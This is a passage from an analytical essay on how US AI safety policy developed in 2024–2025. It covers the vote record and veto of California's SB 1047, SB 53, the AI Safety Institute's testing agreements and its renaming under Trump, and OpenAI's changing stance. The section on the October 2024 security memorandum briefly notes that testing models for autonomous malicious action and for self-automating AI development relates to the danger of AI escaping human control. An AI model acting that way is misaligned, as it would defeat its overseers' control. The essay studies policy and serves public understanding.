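| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
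| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

All of the bill's sponsors in the legislature were Democrats, but at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for it in the Assembly. Legislators were also still listening to warnings of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the analysis members received for the June 18 hearing, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies mention the possibility of human extinction. That same month, House Republicans in Washington ruled out licensing and new agencies.

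Opposition grew over the summer. In May, one senator voted no and seven did not vote, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. In August, nine voted no. The yes votes fell by two, so most of the new opponents had probably not voted in May. The bill was weaker by August than it had been in May, so its demands can't explain why they turned against it. A louder campaign by opponents is a more likely reason.

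The majorities were still large, with 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 30 of 40 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 27 votes in the Senate, as the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) shows, and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The legislature did not attempt an override.

### Opposition from Democrats in Congress

Some of the best-known opponents were California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter from early August, published by the committee's Democrats, Lofgren told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Her main complaint was that companies could be liable for failing to follow federal guidance and standard tests that did not yet exist. Wiener replied on August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California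 Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that innovation and public safety were complementary and that several of Lofgren's claims were mistaken.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored dangers such as misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers of open models to control how other people used those models. Members of Congress rarely take sides on a state bill, and the signers called their step unusual, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Nancy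 Pelosi, the former House speaker, did not sign the letter but separately opposed the bill, warning that it could stifle innovation.

The eight wrote on the day Wiener accepted the amendments, so their letter was partly about a bill that was already changing. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state Assembly, about the new version. They praised its public reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but still wanted the Assembly to reject it. They thought that the tests needed to carry it out were not ready, that the government could do more against biological and chemical weapons by controlling the physical materials, and that a California law could not stop someone in another state from releasing a dangerous open model. They also warned that America's lead over China was not guaranteed. Rivas voted for the bill.

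These letters show that influential Democrats opposed a frontier safety bill well before the election. They are weaker evidence that anyone had changed position. Eshoo's known earlier support for AI regulation was modest, since in 2023 she had only joined Ted Lieu in proposing an AI commission. Lofgren and Eshoo also cited testimony from an October 2023 Science Committee hearing that they said contradicted the assumptions behind SB 1047. That doesn't prove they agreed with the witness at the time, but the committee had heard the argument while Biden was still preparing his order. Several signers, including Khanna, Lofgren and Eshoo, represented parts of Silicon Valley, where harm to the AI industry would also hurt the local economy.

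### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom discussed the bill publicly on September 17 at a Salesforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don’t want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He worried that signing the wrong bills over several years could damage the state's competitiveness, and said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He preferred some of the other AI bills on his desk, which he called "more surgical".

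The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Newsom felt responsible for addressing the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said even its strongest promoters shared. He also joked that his decision on a bill like SB 1047 "depends on who the last person on the call was". If the joke was even partly true, he was still undecided in mid-September.

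In the veto message twelve days later, Newsom (2024) mainly argued that the bill regulated the wrong models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but none on a small one making important decisions in a hospital or a power plant. He said little about competitiveness, beyond noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

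Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in matters of national security. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He cited as examples the work of the US AI Safety Institute and the risk assessments that state agencies were conducting under an order he had signed in September 2023. On the day of the veto, he also recruited AI experts to advise the state and promised to return to the subject with legislators the following year.

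Newsom's 2023 executive order is the best available baseline for judging whether he retreated in 2024. It directed state agencies to study AI's risks and use the technology responsibly, but it put no duties on frontier developers. He therefore had no earlier commitment to regulate them.

### Whether the size threshold was the real objection

The threshold argument has some merit. A biological model trained with 10²³ operations would have been covered by the reporting rule in Biden's order but not by SB 1047. The state agency could not have changed this, because it had no power to lower the bill's $100 million minimum.

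Newsom's complaint that the bill could not adapt is less convincing, because an agency in his own administration would have updated the computing thresholds each year, and he would have appointed five of the nine members of the board that approved the agency's rules. His point about trivial uses also matters less than it seems. The bill's duties attached to the model because a developer cannot know in advance who will misuse it, and a model that writes harmless emails might also be able to help someone make a weapon. On thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Newsom that the threshold was the key question. He described the choice as either requiring companies to develop the most capable models safely or letting them develop the models unsafely and imposing restrictions afterwards.

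Newsom could also have asked for a different threshold while the bill was moving through the legislature. Wiener, an aggrieved party, told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his during that time. On the same weekend, Newsom also vetoed a bill requiring human operators in autonomous trucks, but wrote that he had first offered several amendments to it. On SB 1047 he seems to have waited for the final text and then rejected it, which suggests that a small change would not have satisfied him.

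### Competitiveness, lobbying and ambition

Newsom's concern for California's technology industry was sincere and long-standing. He had been mayor of San Francisco and wrote a book in 2013 urging governments to adopt new technology faster. In 2023, when interest in AI safety was supposedly at its height, he vetoed an earlier version of the truck bill. He was therefore already willing to side with technology companies against a popular Democratic cause, and his veto of SB 1047 was consistent with that. Competitiveness is the explanation with the best support in his record, but this mostly means California's competition with other places. His veto message doesn't mention China, which mattered more to Lofgren and Eshoo.

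Lobbying began early enough to have caused the veto. The analysis for the first round of committee hearings in the spring already listed nine industry associations as opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Their opposition had little visible effect at first, and the bill then passed three Senate committees without a vote against it. The clearest success for lobbying was the August amendments, in which Wiener removed or softened specific provisions that companies had complained about.

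The influence of the bill's opponents on Newsom is harder to establish. Google and Meta together spent almost $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but the *Los Angeles Times* notes that this covered dozens of other policies. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), a letter from a business coalition dated September 6, attacked the bill's liability provisions, its shutdown requirement and its checks on computing customers, which it called "industry-killing". None of these complaints appears in the veto message, which is closer to the coalition letter from August. That letter said the bill should target misuse of AI instead of how companies develop it. Newsom may have taken the argument from that letter, but many others made it too, including Marc Andreessen.

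Newsom also heard from powerful people who wanted him to sign. KQED describes industry insiders lobbying on both sides, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a group of Hollywood celebrities supported the bill. He did not simply do what the technology industry asked. In the same session he signed limits on "addictive" social media feeds for minors, over the objections of NetChoice and a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon. According to Roll Call, he signed 17 AI-related bills in all. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a more modest version of the lobbying explanation, in which a governor who could not judge the technical arguments might have heard so many companies call the bill dangerous that a veto seemed safer.

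Newsom's national ambitions are the least testable explanation for the veto. Commentators often mentioned him as a future presidential candidate, and more than half a dozen technology executives each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. But the bill's supporters could point to polls in which most voters wanted AI safety rules, and a candidate in a Democratic primary needs unions as well as donors. Ambition could have led him to sign or to veto, so the veto is not evidence that ambition motivated him.

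The veto fits badly with two other common explanations for the retreat. The first is that attention to AI safety was shallow. If so, the bill should have faded during the spring, but it kept advancing until Newsom vetoed it. The second is that policymakers stopped worrying because no catastrophe had occurred. Newsom and Lofgren argued that the evidence and the tests did not exist yet, and neither claimed that anyone had shown the models to be safe, so their emphasis on demonstrable risks is weak evidence that they had stopped worrying.

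### Whether Democrats were preparing for a Trump victory

Kamala Harris was ahead in the odds both when the eight Democrats in Congress sent their letter and when Newsom vetoed the bill, so the odds give little reason to think they acted because they expected Trump to win.

The Democrats' own statements are stronger evidence against the idea. Newsom cited the AI Safety Institute as a reason not to rush. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that the states should defer to the federal government on AI. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren commended him and said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance", in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). All three were relying on federal work that depended on the next president. Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's executive order, and the institute had no basis in statute. Democrats who expected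 him to win would have had good reason to want a state law as insurance. Newsom himself wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach may be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress".

Wiener and his allies don't seem to have planned for a Trump presidency either. Their bill required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and required the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with whatever the institute issued. They would hardly have tied their law to the institute if they had expected a hostile administration to take it over.

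Newsom's appeal to federal work may not have been his real reason for the veto, since it is a convenient way to reject a state bill. The industry coalition had used the same argument in the spring, when it asked California to wait for the federal standards that Biden had ordered. The election might also have influenced Newsom, because an unpopular technology law from Harris's home state could have been awkward for her in the last weeks of a close race. No evidence shows that he considered this. If he did, he was trying to help Harris win rather than adjusting to a Trump presidency.

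The bill also divided the tech right. Andreessen, who had endorsed Trump in July, thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". But Elon Musk, who was also backing Trump, supported SB 1047, even though his relations with Newsom had soured. If Newsom had wanted to please Trump's allies in the industry, he would have had to choose between them.

The veto created pressure for federal action. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that the lawmakers who had presented Congress's work as the alternative to the bill now faced calls to deliver it.

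### SB 53 in 2025

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. The new bill followed the recommendations of the experts Newsom had recruited, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office. Because the same governor considered both bills on the same subject, comparing them helps show what he had objected to in SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
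|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
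| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report the most serious to the state's emergency services office |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training, 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |

SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. A company must explain how it manages catastrophic risk and then do what it said, but the state does not decide whether the plan is good enough. Legislators weakened the bill further before the final votes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use internally. For a model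 that cost $100 million to train, the largest fine for a first violation is a tenth of what it would have been under SB 1047.

The bill had changed much more than Newsom's position had. SB 53 dropped the provisions that would have cost companies most, namely the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability for releasing a dangerous model. It kept the size threshold, which his veto message had criticized at length, so a small, specialized model can escape SB 53 just as it would have escaped SB 1047. Newsom might reasonably have thought that a crude threshold was acceptable for a duty to publish information but not for one that could lead to large penalties. But in that case, the burden on companies bothered him more than the threshold did, which is closer to what he said at the Salesforce conference than to what he wrote in the veto message.

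Newsom may also have become more willing to regulate frontier AI because Trump won, which is the opposite of what the anticipation explanation requires. By September 2025 the federal work that he had cited as a reason for patience was largely gone, and a Democratic governor had an obvious reason to fill the gap. The effect may have been small, since Newsom had recruited the experts and promised new legislation before the election.

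SB 53 is also the best evidence for the claim that safety advocates had asked for too much, since it was a lighter bill on the same subject from the same senator, and it became law after SB 1047 was vetoed. But large majorities in the legislature had voted for SB 1047, so its demands were too much for the governor and the industry, though not for most legislators.

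## The executive branch before and after the vote

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he cited the AI Safety Institute's work as an example of the evidence that rules should be based on. The institute belonged to the executive branch, where President Biden could act without Congress. His administration kept adding frontier safety measures until twelve days before the election, and President Trump began undoing them the day he took office.

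The record below lists policy and staff separately, because either can change without the other.

| Date | Policy | People |
|---|---|---|
| January 26, 2024 | Commerce Department sends AI developers a mandatory survey | |
| February 2024 | | Elizabeth Kelly becomes the institute's director |
| March 2024 | Congress provides the institute's first $10 million | |
| April 16, 2024 | | Paul Christiano and four others join the institute's leadership |
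| July 26, 2024 | Institute's first draft guidance for developers | |
| August 29, 2024 | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | |
| September 11, 2024 | Proposed rule on reporting by developers of large models | |
| October 24, 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI | |
| *November 5, 2024* | *Election* | |
| December 5, 2024 | | Trump chooses David Sacks to lead on AI and cryptocurrency |
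| January 20, 2025 | Trump cancels Biden's executive order | Biden's political appointees leave office |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs his own order on AI | |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance criticizes AI safety policy in Paris | Kelly leaves; news reports describe planned layoffs |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames the institute and changes its purpose | |

### The survey, the budget and the first hires

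Biden's order gave the Commerce Department until January 28, 2024 to make developers of the largest models report to the government. Two days before the deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were building or planning such models, as it later explained in the Federal Register (2024). It particularly wanted safety test results, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The strongest frontier safety measure of 2023 took effect on time, but as a single survey, and the continuing reports the order called for needed a permanent rule.

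The institute started with little money. Senators of both parties had requested its first $10 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. But Congress cut the total budget of NIST, the institute's parent agency, by more than 10% that year (Robusto 2025, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*). For the following year, Biden requested $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work, including the institute (IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*). NIST requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. Senate appropriators agreed to NIST's whole request, while the House proposed giving the agency $83.5 million less than it requested. In January 2025, Robusto was still urging Congress to settle the difference. Robusto's employer,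 Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigned for the money, but it is clear from the figures that Congress caused the shortage.

The institute got its first two leaders in February 2024, when Kelly became director and Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. On April 16, the day Senator Romney's group proposed its license, the department announced five more leaders and described their roles in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

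Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models follow human intentions. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep future AI systems in line with human interests, and started a project to test frontier models from outside the companies that built them. His job at the institute was to design and run tests for abilities that could threaten national security. The administration could easily have chosen someone less closely associated with severe harm, so his appointment suggests that it had not lost interest in the subject.

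Mark Latonero, who took charge of the institute's international work, had been deputy director of a White House office on AI, so his departure from the White House moved an experienced official closer to frontier testing. Kelly was still director when the institute signed its agreements with companies in August, and a photograph published with Leicht's article shows her at an international meeting of safety institutes in San Francisco more than two weeks after the vote. Other officials may have left during 2024, but departures can explain a change of policy only if policy changed, and the administration withdrew none of its main frontier safety measures before the election.

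### The testing agreements

Much of what agencies did in 2024 followed a timetable set by the October 2023 executive order on AI. In late July they reported finishing every task due within 270 days, and Apple joined the 15 companies that had already made voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Six days before the vote, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than one hundred tasks, all on schedule. These are the administration's own figures, and a task could be as small as writing a report, but the count does show that agencies did not quietly abandon the order as the election approached.

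Measures the order had not required are better evidence of how committed the administration still was. On August 29, a day after SB 1047 passed the California Assembly, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work with the companies to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

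Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. The institute could not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in its tests. Still, in 2023 companies had promised only to run their own tests, partly with independent experts. A year later the government had its own testers and a way to access unreleased models. The institute published results for an Anthropic model in November and an OpenAI model in December, both after the vote but before Trump took office.

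### The proposed reporting rule

On September 11, less than two months before the election, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule to replace the January survey. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, would cover anyone in the United States who trains a model or acquires a computing cluster above the main thresholds in Biden's order, or plans to within six months.

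Every three months, these companies would have had to notify the bureau by email. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped all of this work would have had to confirm each quarter, for seven more quarters, that it was still doing none.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours or so a year. It said the model threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Like SB 1047, the rule was meant for the next generation of models. The bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mostly on biological data, for which the order set a lower threshold.

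Much of the bureau's explanation was about military strength. It wrote that American defense companies would need frontier models to stay competitive, and that the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of such models. The bureau had to connect AI safety to defense production because the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to study whether industry can support national defense. Biden had chosen that law in 2023, so the military language does not by itself show a turn from safety to promotion.

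The bureau took more than ten months to get from the executive order to a proposed rule. The public had until October 11 to comment, which left the bureau about three months to finish the rule before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy of the rule collected ten days after the election, lists it as not yet final, and the bureau did not finish it in time. A final rule would have been harder to undo than the order, because an agency usually has to go through a public process to withdraw one, while a president can cancel an executive order with a signature.

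### The October memorandum

Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on October 24, twelve days before the vote. Officials who briefed reporters the evening before the signing called it a "formal charter" for the AI Safety Institute (White House's *Background Press Call* (2024)). The institute had existed for almost a year, but Congress had not given it a basis in law. The next president could withdraw a memorandum, unlike a statute, but this one gave the institute written duties and deadlines.

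The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing. Its tasks included:

- within 180 days, trying to test at least two frontier models before their release;
- within 180 days, publishing guidance on measuring and reducing the risks of powerful models;
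- within 270 days, and every year afterwards, reporting to the president on its findings and on whether developers' safeguards worked.

The tests would measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models able to do these things. The last two abilities are closely related to the danger of AI escaping human control. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department would develop them for nuclear and radiological threats. Other agencies had 30 days to share the results of their own AI safety tests with the institute.

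Testing remained voluntary, and the instruction to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". If a model turned out to be dangerous, the institute would tell the developer and recommend changes, but the memorandum gave it no power to require them.

All the testing deadlines fell after the next president's inauguration. The National Security Agency's was February 21, 2025, and the institute's first was April 22. The dates suggest that the memorandum's drafters were not trying to get the testing done before a Trump presidency. They may have expected Kamala Harris to win, or simply set deadlines that agencies could meet.

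### Whether Sullivan's speech marked a turn

On the day Biden signed the memorandum, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it at the National Defense University in Washington. Sullivan (2024) warned in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* that America's lead was not guaranteed and that the government had to adopt AI faster than its rivals. He also wanted more chips, more skilled immigrants, and tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power for data centers.

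The AI Now Institute cites this speech as an early sign that the government saw itself mainly as an "enabler of the AI industry". If so, the executive branch's retreat began before the vote, and Trump's victory only sped it up.

The memorandum offers some support for this view. It told officials to streamline permits for data centers and visas for AI specialists, and asked agencies to help private AI companies guard against foreign spies. AI Now also complains that the memorandum recast a program providing computing power to academic researchers, originally a counterweight to the big companies, as a way to compete with other countries. The memorandum does say that the program should keep American AI research competitive, but also that the computing power should go to universities and nonprofits that would otherwise lack it.

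The best evidence that the White House had become less eager to regulate comes from the press briefing. A reporter mentioned the fight over SB 1047 and asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. An official replied that the White House was still working with Congress on various proposals, and that the memorandum dealt with the government's own commitments. In July 2023 the White House had named bipartisan legislation as a next step after the voluntary commitments. The official sounded less eager in 2024, but this was one unnamed person's reply at an event about something else, and by then SB 1047 had failed and Congress was running out of time.

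The speech itself is weaker evidence. Sullivan was talking to military officers about a memorandum on national security, so he stressed how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. Most of his demands for speed concerned the government's own use of AI, and he did not ask for companies to have fewer safety duties. He also said the government should test the most advanced systems before their release, which the institute had just arranged to do.

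Sullivan defended safety partly as a way to move faster, saying that people hesitate to use systems they don't trust and that safety standards had once allowed trains to run faster. Though this makes safety sound like a means of winning a race, Kelly had made much the same argument in August, when she announced the testing agreements and called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation." Biden's 2023 order had also already made American leadership in AI a goal and, in section 4.8, asked for this memorandum. The speech would mark a turn if the administration had been promoting industry at the expense of safety measures, but in October 2024 it was expanding both its support for industry and its safety measures.

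People who wanted lighter regulation could also welcome the testing. The Center for Data Innovation's *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024) counted the institute's new role among the memorandum's strongest parts and considered it a way to support American innovation. Government testing that a company can decline suits industry well, so AI Now is right to object that most work labeled as safety was voluntary and led by companies. But that was equally true in 2023, so it does not show a retreat in 2024. AI Now also describes the change under Trump as a "total reversal" of federal policy, so it dates the main break to after the election.

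### From the vote to the cancellation of the order

The Federal Communications Commission stopped developing AI rules almost immediately after Trump won, following long-standing customs for a change of administration, according to ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations*. On November 7, the Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) predicted that Trump would radically scale back federal efforts to define good practice for the AI industry. It warned that canceling Biden's order could disrupt or end the institute's testing.

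Trump's appointments made a policy change more likely. On December 5 he chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for his campaign, as White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios, who had worked on technology policy in Trump's first term, took over the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became an adviser on AI. Sacks later complained of a "doomer industrial complex", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Elon Musk, who had supported SB 1047, was also close to Trump, and Americans for Responsible Innovation publicly urged Trump to make him the top adviser on AI. The tech right was therefore divided over safety rules, but Trump gave the main AI job to someone skeptical of them.

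On January 20, 2025, Trump canceled Biden's Executive Order 14110, as he had promised in his campaign. He signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", three days later. The new order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy.

Biden's order had only required developers to report information to the government, so Platformer overstates the change when it writes that Trump's new order effectively ended requirements to test AI models for safety. Trump ended the reporting requirement and chose not to replace it, although the Defense Production Act remained in force and would have let him make the same demand.

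### Staff losses and a new name

Kelly left the institute in early February 2025, about two weeks after the inauguration. New presidents usually replace their predecessor's appointees, so her departure does not by itself show hostility to the institute. It also did not cause the change of policy, since Trump had already canceled the executive order on which much of the institute's work was based.

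Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was planning mass layoffs that would hit the institute hard. The Center for AI Policy called the reported plans "an alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop effective and responsible AI. The administration was then dismissing recently hired staff across the government because they had less legal protection. The institute had done most of its hiring in the previous year, so it was bound to suffer. The layoffs would have weakened safety testing, but they are poor evidence that officials meant to weaken it.

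The administration's public statements were much clearer. In Paris that February, Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. He treated safety as an obstacle to speed. No senior official in the Biden administration had talked this way in 2024, and Sullivan had presented safety as a way to move faster.

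In June 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had never been a regulator, and companies could ignore its guidance and refuse its tests.

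### What ended and what survived

Trump clearly abolished Biden's executive order and, with it, the duty to report. This left the unfinished reporting rule without the order it was meant to carry out. The administration also dropped "safety" from the institute's name and gave the renamed center a new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.

The government also kept a body for testing frontier models in the same agency, and companies still worked with it voluntarily. On February 10, three weeks after Trump canceled the order, the data company Scale AI announced that it would help the institute evaluate models, according to a source cited by AI Now. CAISI kept the job of looking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which had been central to the October memorandum. Trump's January 20 order did not cancel that memorandum. Testing continued despite the Center for AI Policy's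 fear that it might end altogether, and the government expanded it in 2026.

The institute probably survived because it threatened so few people. Leicht had argued that such institutes get into trouble mostly through association with more controversial policies, which in the American case meant Biden's order. Trump revoked that binding order within a day of taking office. He could then keep the voluntary institute and its testers, while changing its name and dropping some of its purpose.

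The dates rule out a single retreat that began before the election and continued after it. Licensing stalled in Congress in 2023 and 2024, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in the same period the executive branch was hiring, testing and writing rules. Its reversals all came after the vote. Biden was unlikely to undo his own measures, so the lack of earlier reversals is to be expected. But his administration could have let the work weaken less visibly by leaving the institute without a prominent head of safety, putting off the reporting rule until after the election, or limiting the memorandum to military use, and it did none of these things.

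### What a Harris administration would probably have kept

Harris would almost certainly have kept the executive order. The White House credited both her and Biden with obtaining the companies' voluntary commitments, and officials at the October briefing said she had taken a leading role in an international declaration on military AI. She would have had no obvious reason to rename the institute, and its work to meet the memorandum's deadlines could have gone ahead in spring 2025. Even a new president from the same party replaces many officials, so some of the institute's leaders might have left anyway.

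If Harris had won, the reporting rule would probably have become final, perhaps with changes. The comment period had closed, the rule affected at most 15 companies, and the order required some version of it. Opponents could have gone to court to challenge the use of a defense production law to collect safety information, and they might have won. Congress could have passed a bill to cancel the rule, but Harris could have vetoed it.

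Harris would probably also have kept the parts of Biden's policy that AI Now disliked. Sullivan's plans for data centers, chips and faster military adoption were administration policy, and rivalry with China would have been just as pressing after a Democratic victory. Her 2023 speech in London emphasized harms AI was already causing, so she might have given more attention to discrimination and fraud than to catastrophe.

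There is little evidence that Harris would have gone much further on frontier safety. In October 2024 the Biden administration had no licensing proposal and would not say that it wanted to make the companies' commitments binding. Licensing would have required a law, and the Senate did not have the votes to pass one. The AI Safety Institute would also have needed more money from Congress, and the House had proposed giving its parent agency, NIST, far less than the agency requested.

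## How AI companies' positions changed during 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test its unreleased models and also opposed SB 1047. Earlier that year it had disbanded a team working on the control of superhuman AI and dropped a ban on military use of its products. These decisions do not necessarily reflect a single change in position, because a company can cut its internal safety work or sell to the military without seeking weaker laws.

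The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and abandoned that position as power shifted toward opponents of regulation. Air Street Press connects the companies' new patriotism to Trump's rising chances of winning the election. Both describe the industry largely as a single group, although the leading companies started from quite different positions.

### OpenAI's public position

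In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also revoke licenses, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Senator Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Altman made this specific request four months before Blumenthal and Hawley announced their own licensing framework. But no bill existed yet, so OpenAI gave up nothing by making the request.

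In a think tank interview on May 7, 2024, recorded in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), Altman agreed with the spirit of regulatory thresholds based on computing power because they spare startups, but he expected much smaller models to become powerful too. He preferred safety tests for quite powerful models, with "some sort of regime" for any that the tests showed could cause harm. He also thought countries might need "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic dangers, as they have for nuclear material.

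The license Altman proposed in 2023 was also meant to depend on what a model could do, so his position had changed less than it might seem. But "some sort of regime" is vaguer than an agency that can revoke a license. If his position did soften, it did so when the presidential race was about even.

In a letter dated August 21 opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) told Senator Wiener that it supported the bill's focus on safety but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that biological and nuclear dangers were matters for federal agencies with the right expertise, and that states competing for the same few experts would weaken the federal effort. He also warned that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon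 Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Wiener's claim was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the bill but did not dispute the duties it would impose.

Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, so opposing a state law did not contradict him. The federal measures that OpenAI supported by August 2024 matter more. Kwon wrote that lawmakers had presented a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI had endorsed, but none of the three would have regulated a frontier model. One would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, with voluntary standards, and the others concerned computing power for researchers and AI education. Kwon also praised Biden's executive order for its "voluntary commitments", although its main frontier safety provision was a mandatory duty to report.

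After the election, OpenAI's language became harsher. On January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office, OpenAI (2025) published an economic plan that cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited cars to four miles per hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a flag. OpenAI blamed regulation for stunting the British car industry.

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that he called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. According to the rough transcript on Coconote, a transcription service, he was answering a narrower question about "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" like Europe's. Few witnesses would defend anything described that way, but a license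 is a form of prior approval, so his answer still conflicts with the licensing he proposed in 2023. Fortune (2025) called his 2023 and 2025 appearances "worlds away" from each other.

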